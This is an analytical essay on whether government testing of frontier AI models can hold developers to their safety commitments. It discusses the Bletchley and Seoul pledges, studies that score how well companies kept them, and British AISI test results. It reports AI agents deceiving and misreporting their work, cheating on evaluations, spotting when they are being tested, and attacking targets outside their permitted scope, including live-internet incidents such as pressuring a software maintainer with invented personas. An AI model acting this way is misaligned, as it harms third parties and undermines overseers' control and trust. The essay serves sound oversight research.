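# Government access to frontier AI models as a way to hold developers to their safety commitments

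## The case for government access to AI models

Government access to frontier AI models means that public employees test or inspect the most capable AI systems themselves, usually before developers release them to customers. Britain opened the first public body for this work in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same week. Supporters argue that access lets a government learn what the models can do, and that companies are more likely to keep their safety promises if they expect to be checked. Learning about the models requires access and skilled staff, but holding companies to their promises also requires several other things, most of which the British plan of 2023 left out.

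### What the terms mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, so a frontier model from 2024 no longer qualifies by 2026. The company that trains such a model and decides on its release is its developer. The developers mentioned most often are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A person with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, while white-box access allows them to inspect or modify its internals, including the weights.

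A safety commitment is a developer's public promise to test for, report on or limit a danger from its models. Companies made well-known sets of commitments at the White House in 2023 and around a summit in Seoul in 2024. Many developers now also have a safety framework, a published plan that sets out which capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. In its November update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such plans, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. Most risk management of this kind is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from causing harm or helping someone else cause it. A system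 card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. The British testing body, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), described four kinds. Automated tests put sets of questions to a model and score the answers. In red-teaming, specialists try to draw out dangerous abilities or break the safeguards. Uplift studies measure how much further people get at a harmful task with the model than with ordinary tools such as internet search. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a goal and let it act. In 2023, the research group METR gave an AI agent a single instruction, to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered. The agent planned an email scam, and in one run it researched the student accurately and drafted the message,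 but failed to set up an account to send it from. Agents have improved a great deal since then.

Developers do most of the testing before a release. Evaluation by outsiders before a model reaches customers is usually called pre-deployment testing. The two most prominent government testers are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), which dropped "Safety" from its name in 2025, and the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, which most sources call CAISI and which became CAISSI in autumn 2026. Private groups also test models. An auditor is a private body that checks a developer's safety claims against evidence the public cannot see.

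Nearly all of this depends on the developer's consent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) similarly notes that companies can limit private evaluators' access or drop their services. Testing that waits for a release can also miss a developer's internal use of a model, whether during training, before public release, or without any public release.

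### Sunak's argument

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, gave the argument for government testing its best-known form at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, relied on five premises:

1. Nobody tests the safety of AI except the organisations that develop it.
2. Even the developers do not always fully understand what their models could become able to do.
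3. Developers have incentives to build the best models fastest.
4. Only governments can properly assess risks to national security.
5. Only states have the power and the legitimacy to keep people safe.

He concluded that the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework" and the government should build its own ability to understand and evaluate models. He had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and now announced the institute that would take over its work.

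The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the new body's founding paper, reported that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the top companies and that a small number of private organisations did some as well. The claim that only developers test was therefore slightly exaggerated. More importantly, the paper said that governments and other outsiders could not verify the companies' results.

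The engineers who build a model cannot fully foresee its abilities, but this is a weaker argument for government access than it seems, because a government team with less time and less information will not automatically do better. A second team does bring different expertise and some distance from the group that built the model. Brundage and colleagues emphasize these advantages and cite research on how close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts.

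Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which competition to release models quickly puts pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. This is a good reason to want an independent tester, but it does not show that the tester should be a government. They propose private auditors, partly to avoid depending entirely on the state for technical skill and agility.

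The case for giving access to the state in particular therefore rests on national security and on power. The founding paper's national security argument is that tests in this area require very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice would really help someone make a chemical weapon, a tester needs to know which steps defeat most people who try, and governments keep that kind of information secret. This seems to me the hardest premise to answer, but it covers only some of what companies promise, since checking whether a developer published a system card, for example, requires no classified knowledge.

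(Correction to the paragraph above: the garbled sentence should read "This is the hardest of the five premises to answer, though it covers only some of what companies promise.")

Only the premise about power bears on enforcement, because a state, unlike an auditor, can compel a company. Yet Sunak made no use of that premise. In the same speech he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because his government presumed in favour of innovation and because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood.

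Academics objected the same day. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called this view of the state of knowledge too bleak, and warned that a government that waits will only ever react to harm. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher, argued from the history of car safety that no industry can regulate itself. Sunak's plan to test first and legislate later was defensible in 2023, but it is harder to defend three years later, when AISI still depends on developers' goodwill.

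### The agreement at Bletchley Park

At the AI Safety Summit on 2 November 2023, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, backed a joint statement on testing. Rappler reported that China, which had signed a broader declaration the day before, did not sign this statement. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called it a landmark agreement to test new models before their release.

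The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not oblige companies to hand over a model or to delay a launch after a bad result. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, governments plan to invest in public testing "depending on their circumstances", and tests for harmful capabilities "should" take place before and after release. Sunak spoke of monitoring models during training, according to City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak* (2023), but *Safety Testing* has no provision for this. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said that voluntary commitments would not be meaningful without more accountability.

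### Understanding the risks and enforcing the promises

The claim that access helps a state understand AI predates Sunak's speech and does not depend on any company's promise. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) proposed that governments invest in measuring the capabilities and impacts of AI systems. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if governments cannot see how AI is being developed, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials know it exists. Even partial, friendly access helps a government understand AI, and it can use what it learns to prepare defences or draft better laws.

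Enforcement is harder because it matters most when the developer doesn't want anyone to look. A company about to break its commitments has much more reason to turn testers away than one that intends to keep them, so voluntary access is likely to be less secure in the cases where governments need it.

There is some evidence that access improves developers' conduct even without penalties. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers identified safety problems that developers then fixed before release, and they suggest that the expectation of a review may encourage companies to invest in safeguards earlier. But these developers agreed that the problems needed fixing and found the fixes acceptable, so these cases are weak evidence of what the same developers would do if a finding meant cancelling a launch.

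### Five steps from a promise to a consequence

For a safety commitment to bind a developer that would rather ignore it, five things have to be in place:

1. a testable promise, with terms clear enough that an outsider could find it broken;
2. access to the model and to the relevant evidence, in time to matter;
3. expertise to run the tests and interpret them;
4. a finding that reaches someone other than the developer;
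5. a consequence for breach.

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, promises not to release any model that can break into three or more of ten named practice networks without human help. Its newest model can break into four. With all five steps in place, government testers run the ten attacks before release, count four successes and inform a regulator, which blocks the release. The following cases each remove one step and keep the other four.

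If Larkfield had promised only not to release models with "unacceptable" cyber risk, its promise would not be testable. When the testers reported four networks, Larkfield could reply that four is acceptable, and the regulator would have no wording to hold against it. Some real frameworks have this weakness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a review of company practices, found that these frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Larkfield's original promise also covers only release, so the company could run the model internally for a year without breaking it.

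Without government access, the only count of successes is Larkfield's own. Its staff may have given the model an hour per network and recorded two successes. An outsider reading the system card may not learn how long the model had, and so cannot tell that it would have crossed the threshold in a longer test. Access after the launch, or to an earlier version of the model, protects the promise no better than no access at all.

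A lack of expertise is harder to notice. Testers who equip a model with poor tools may see it fail at nine networks out of ten and clear it in a report that the regulator believes. AISI's founding paper anticipated research on cases where evaluators underestimate a system. The problem has since worsened because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

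If the testers report only to the developer, Larkfield can still launch after being told in confidence that they counted four networks. Publishing the finding would solve this problem, but so would a confidential report to a regulator with the power to act.

Without a consequence for the developer, the official who reads the report can only write a letter. If the finding became public, Larkfield might lose some customers to bad publicity, but that penalty may be small compared with what it would lose by letting a competitor launch first.

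The arrangement is fragile because all five steps have to hold. If each step had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice the steps affect one another. For example, a state that can fine a company will probably get access more easily. Under Sunak's plan, the government funded expertise and requested access. The plan provided for sharing findings with policymakers where appropriate, but it let companies word their own promises and set no consequences for breaking them.

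### Objections to a government tester

Some critics doubt that states can hire and fund enough expertise. The American centre's budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's according to AP, lends some support to their view. Others fear political control, and this worry grew when AP reported in November 2026 that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Secrecy can also keep findings from the public. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes how administration officials told the centre to stop issuing its assessments.

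Each additional organisation that holds a dangerous model or a company's secrets is another place they can leak from. The tests themselves can also go wrong. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents acted against real people. A government may also want a dangerous capability for its own intelligence services, which would give it a reason to keep quiet about it. Customers may take a government test as an endorsement, even though the AI Safety Institute wrote in 2024 that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe" and offered no warranty that its feedback was accurate.

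## What AI companies promised and what they did

The first of the five steps is a testable promise, which developers can make without any government's help. They did so on a large scale at the White House in 2023 and again around the Seoul summit in 2024. Researchers have since scored how well the companies kept these promises, but all of that scoring predates the White House accord of September 2026.

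### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets them out. The companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", with particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that control physical equipment or copy themselves. They also promised to publish a report with each significant new model, including the safety evaluations they had run. They promised only to "work toward" sharing information about dangers with governments and each other.

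The testing promise applied to "major public releases", so a company could use a model internally indefinitely without testing it. It also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Read literally, the promise never required a company that stayed slightly behind the leader to test its models. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the commitments to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best, as Wang, Huang and colleagues noted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Apple signed in July 2024, which brought the total to 16.

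None of the eight commitments covers what a company should do after a bad result, and none mentions delaying or withholding a model. The preamble does give companies a duty to make sure their products are safe before release. The White House called the commitments "only a first step", and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on the same issues came into force.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

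In May 2024, Britain and South Korea obtained safety commitments from sixteen AI companies, including developers from China and the United Arab Emirates. The UK government had added more companies to the list by February 2025. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. It would publish these thresholds in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

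This goes well beyond the White House text, since it covers development as well as release and includes a point at which the company has to stop. But the company itself chooses that point, measures how close the model is to it and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The company should consider results from outside evaluators and its home government "as appropriate".

Outsiders who want to check on the companies can point to one sentence in the commitments: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." That sentence is weakened considerably by another, which lets the companies' approaches to all of these commitments "evolve in the future" as long as the companies explain the changes in public.

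### Scoring the White House commitments

To check whether companies had kept their promises to the White House, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a direct quotation from the commitments. The red-teaming commitment, for example, became three questions: whether the company red-teams its models internally, whether it brings in outsiders, and whether the red-teaming covers every risk on the White House's list. A company earned a point for a question if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that the answer was yes.

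Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attribute much of it to the commitments' ambiguous wording.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%). The averages for each commitment were:

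| Commitment | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

The watermarking score overstates what the companies did, because half of them make no audio or image models and passed automatically. The other half averaged 84%. The score for securing weights is 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results, and is the lowest either way. The difference matches the effect of a single company's score. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points, but the detailed scores give it full marks.

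All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps market the models, but only five published safety evaluations. Eight showed that they used outside red-teamers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may well have done good work in private. This matters most for the security of model weights, where publishing the details could help a thief. The scores can also be too generous. The researchers used only companies' own disclosures and left out leaks and journalism, so a company could earn points for good documentation regardless of what it did in practice. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships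 with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also do not show whether a company changed anything because of the commitments or would have done the same without them.

### Scores since then

Later reviews have scored companies on different criteria, so their results can't be combined with the 53% to show a trend. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are perhaps to be expected against the standards of much older industries, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

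In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published grades that seven outside experts gave nine companies, based on public documents and a company survey. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies that the institute had also graded the previous winter, four did worse and only Meta improved. The institute had added two indicators since then, on military use and on the handling of serious incidents, which may explain part of the decline. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable alternative.

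### Vague, broken and rewritten promises

In the seventh White House commitment, companies promised, among other things, to advance privacy and protect children. Wang and colleagues could not tell from the text what would count as doing enough. Without that standard, no one can show whether a company has kept or broken a promise like this.

The signatories agreed in Seoul to set thresholds that others could assess, but their safety frameworks fell short. Every company in the review by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", and most companies used phrases such as "may consider" even for major decisions such as pausing development. The review acknowledges that this discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. But it also makes enforcement harder. California can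 now fine a company for violating its own framework, but what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

A breach is much easier to find when the promise is clear. Zhipu.ai, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments, which required it to publish a safety framework by the French summit in February 2025. Using evidence up to June 2026, almost 16 months after that deadline, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai had still not published one. The company had answered the institute's survey, so the reviewers probably did not overlook the document. Z.ai largely defers to Chinese regulation, which may serve some of the same purposes but does not fulfill its Seoul commitment. Anyone can check this promise without model access or technical skill, but the only visible penalty for breaking it was a poor grade.

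Anthropic's pledge to pause is a harder case because the company changed it openly. In earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic built the new version around documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, so it now promises more planning and reporting.

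There is a respectable argument for the motive in Semafor's title, to avoid slowing development. If the most careful developer pauses while its rivals continue, less careful companies take the lead, and the pause may make nobody safer. The developer that paused would also have less influence over what the others did next.

The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, accused companies of planning to release new systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

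On commitments, the critics have the stronger argument. A company with a comfortable lead can pause without losing it. A pledge to pause is most useful in a close race, when the pressure to continue is greatest, but Anthropic's no longer applies then. If every leading company waits for the others to stop, none will stop first. Stelling and colleagues saw a similar danger in frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors, since all the companies could then lower their standards together.

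Several companies now say they would support a pause if everyone joined. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers depend on developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify. Verifiers would need enough access to check that developers were keeping to those terms.

Whether the rewrite broke the Seoul commitments is debatable. The companies promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain, and they made no exception for what competitors might do. But they also reserved the right to change their approach if they gave public reasons, and a company could defend almost any revision on that basis.

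### What a reader can check in a system card

A developer that has promised not to release a dangerous model usually explains in the system card why its new model is safe enough to release. The reasoning generally follows the company's safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that all the frameworks it studied included capability thresholds, evaluations to check whether a model was approaching them, and stronger security and safeguards for models that were.

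Larkfield, the fictional company from the previous section, promised not to release a model that could break into three or more of ten practice networks. Suppose it now publishes a system card that clears its latest model. Its argument would need four premises:

1. The threshold is three networks.
2. The model broke into two in the company's tests.
3. The tests drew out the best the model could do.
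4. The company is releasing the same model that it tested.

A reader can check the first premise against Larkfield's framework and confirm that two is less than three, but has to take the other premises largely on trust. Testing the public product may not be enough to check them, because its safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do.

In some model cards, developers need a different argument for safety because their tests do not rule out dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards. The safety conclusion then depends on how well the safeguards work, which outsiders can partly test by trying to get around them. But outsiders cannot measure how much help the model would give without its safeguards,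 which determines how strong the safeguards need to be.

Careful reading can reveal omissions without the developer's cooperation. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no data on whether its models could automate AI research, and no procedure for deciding about release once a model crossed a threshold. But a card can only cover what the developer knows when it publishes. In September 2026 OpenAI was still reviewing what its newer models had done during testing and warned that it might find more incidents (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

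More disclosure may not be enough for the most capable models. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that when a model can detect an evaluation and adjust its behaviour, even full access to its weights and training logs does not solve the problem. This is a good reason not to expect too much from access, but an outsider with only the system card is even worse off.

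Outsiders have sometimes disagreed with companies about whether they met their commitments. Meta claimed to have met the White House commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave it credit for public reporting but not for information sharing, which they thought required more than public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems, so the researchers gave it no point. Both disputes were about what published documents proved. To dispute a company's test result in the same way, the researchers would have had to run the test themselves.

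### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence that a developer will act on its own tests is OpenAI's announcement on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October, in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, to do complex tasks with less human help. Rai reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to do more than it had permission to do, without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

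The new model was better than its predecessor in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it was less likely to stop before completing a task. Jain said it was difficult to train an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permitted scope. OpenAI gave up these improvements a day before its annual developer conference, though no law required it to. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* called this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The decision counts against Russell's claim, at least in its strongest form.

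Still, OpenAI was under public scrutiny when it made this choice. That summer, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company had halted training of its most powerful models the week before. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* adds that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents and that Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June. OpenAI said the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra were a separate case, but it is hard to know whether the company would have made the same choice under less scrutiny.

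Safety and commercial interest also roughly aligned. Customers do not want an agent that misreports its work or uses outside tools without permission, and OpenAI could keep selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that was dangerous mainly to other people.

Outsiders cannot tell how strict OpenAI's safety standard was. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal notes that the report did not name them. It is also unclear whether the company's safety staff could have insisted on the result. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had called on OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI now plans to investigate what went wrong and hopes to build future GPT-6 models on the same base. It does not need any outside body's approval to release them.

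## What British government testers found

Britain's AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model OpenAI shelved, before OpenAI released it in September 2026. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as its best-behaved model so far. AISI found that in one kind of simulated test, it attacked unauthorized targets much more often than OpenAI's older models did. AISI could publish that result, but it had no power to delay the release.

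### How AISI gets its models

AISI has belonged to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet since July 2026, when a government reorganisation dissolved the science department it had been part of. AISI recruited senior people from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford in its first months, and by May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco. Its budget is around $80 million a year, if AP's comparison with the American centre is right.

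Companies cooperate under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as one of the first to sign them with both the US and UK governments. Google DeepMind agreed in December 2025 to expand its research with AISI, and Microsoft began collaborating on testing in May 2026. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the responsible minister, told The Times that he intended to make the agreements mandatory, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. AISI still had no power to require cooperation in 2026.

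The agreements give AISI much more access than customers get. AISI tested unreleased versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 for signs that they would sabotage safety research, and reported on them in April 2026. Developers also let it switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking, and it has attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own models. The terms vary between companies. In sabotage tests published in 2025, AISI could read the full reasoning that Anthropic's models wrote out before answering (their chain of thought), but not GPT-5's.

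AISI may have only days for a particular test. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI ran a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra through its hardest cyber test from 10 to 13 November 2026, and that OpenAI released the model in mid-November. A typical run took more than 15 hours. Four days is enough for a dozen runs in parallel but leaves little time to investigate a strange result before the launch.

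AISI publishes its research on methods, some of its testing software, and results on named models. In July 2026 it reported that every model it had tested for cheating on evaluations had tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. But outsiders cannot see what AISI tells companies or ministers in private, so its publications are an incomplete record of what it has found.

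### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI tests hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI gave the model ten attempts at the range, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed the whole attack in three of the ten. No model had completed it before. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

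In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts, where the earlier version had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had reported two of ten, based on AISI's first report on the model. With ten attempts, one extra success raises the rate by ten percentage points, so these results are too rough to rank models with similar scores.

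AISI could run the same private test on both companies' models. A developer would struggle to make that comparison alone, since it does not normally have its rivals' unreleased models. AISI's May results also suggested that a model can become much better at hacking while keeping the same name. A company that promises to test each new model may therefore miss an important change if it treats the improved version as the same model.

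In the same post, AISI estimated how quickly these abilities were growing. It looked at the length of task a model could complete with an 80% chance of success, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. AISI could not say by how much, because the models had succeeded at nearly all its tests. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours.

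AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. The tests don't show that the models could break into a well-run company, because AISI had already given them access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI promised to build harder ranges.

The first results from a harder range came out on 1 December 2026. AISI had spent five months building the range, Zero Energy, which simulates a research company with much stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Diario TI reports that AISI had not expected any public model to succeed in 2026. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI models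 crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, AISI called the progress since April "striking" and described its results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had again switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team to respond to an attack. One important Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI had intended, though they still had to devise new techniques to get from there to the goal.

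OpenAI had already classified both Astra models at the highest level of cyber danger in its safety framework, so AISI's result supported the company's assessment. OpenAI released the models on the grounds that its safeguards would prevent misuse, a claim that AISI's result did not address.

The result was more immediately useful to possible victims. The NCSC's Peter Haigh told British organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to patch systems exposed to the internet within hours instead of days. This is an example of government access helping a state prepare without changing what a developer does.

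### Agents on the live internet

AISI made its most alarming finding of the year by accident. In late July 2026 it was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, in 122 runs across seven models. It had given the agents real internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. On the morning of 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within about an hour.

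AISI's *Incident Report* reports that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused. Agents also tried to persuade real people to run harmful files, and one left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

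In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of 35 (3%). These percentages are a poor way to compare the two models because the runs affected one another. Most of the overstepping came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. OpenAI (2026) adds that Sol reused a login token that another company's agent had left in public. Sol might have behaved differently if it had been the only model in the test.

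AISI publicly reported that an agent had carried out a sustained deception against a real person without being told to. According to Scientific American, AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen. Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own that month, but those had a more innocent explanation. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, whereas Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, and someone had connected them by mistake.

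AISI reported mixed evidence on whether Mythos 5 knew that it was dealing with real people. The instructions listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named some systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without leaving the test. That mistake cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed.

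These conditions make the incident weak evidence of how the models behave for ordinary customers, who use them with the filters on and rarely ask them to break into anything. The conditions are closer to those inside a developer or a testing body, where staff regularly run powerful models with fewer restrictions. AISI reached the same conclusion and warned that agents in such privileged settings could cause harm even if nobody intended to misuse them.

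The incident also showed the limits of AISI's own expertise. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed it. AISI monitored its systems in general but did not watch the agents as they worked. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It has since promised live monitoring and tighter network controls, and asked METR to review the incident. AISI deserves credit for publishing an account of its mistakes within about a week, but OpenAI did not hear about its model's part in the incident until 3 August, six days after the alert.

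### GPT-6 Astra and its permitted limits

For its next test, AISI recreated this kind of behaviour inside a simulation, where it could not hurt anyone. It gave agents a security task and watched for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people rely on. The targets were outside the scope of the task, and AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed such an attack:

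| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (before release) | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so vague instructions explain only part of the behaviour.

OpenAI's own tests had given the opposite result. Its launch announcement described a new evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accordingly described the new model as better at staying within its authorised scope.

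Both sets of results could be accurate. OpenAI based its evaluation on the Hugging Face incident, and a model may behave well in similar situations but badly in others. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that 34 of these, about one in 1,600, produced a serious warning about GPT-6 Astra, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra, the newer model, may well be safer in everyday work and still be more dangerous in the situation AISI chose. A customer who read only that Astra had never exceeded its limits in OpenAI's test would have trusted it too much.

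AISI designed the scenario to bring out this behaviour, and OpenAI's normal safeguards are supposed to block it, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often the model would attack anyone in ordinary use. The model may also have realised it was in a simulation and acted less carefully as a result. AISI thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, but could not say how likely that was.

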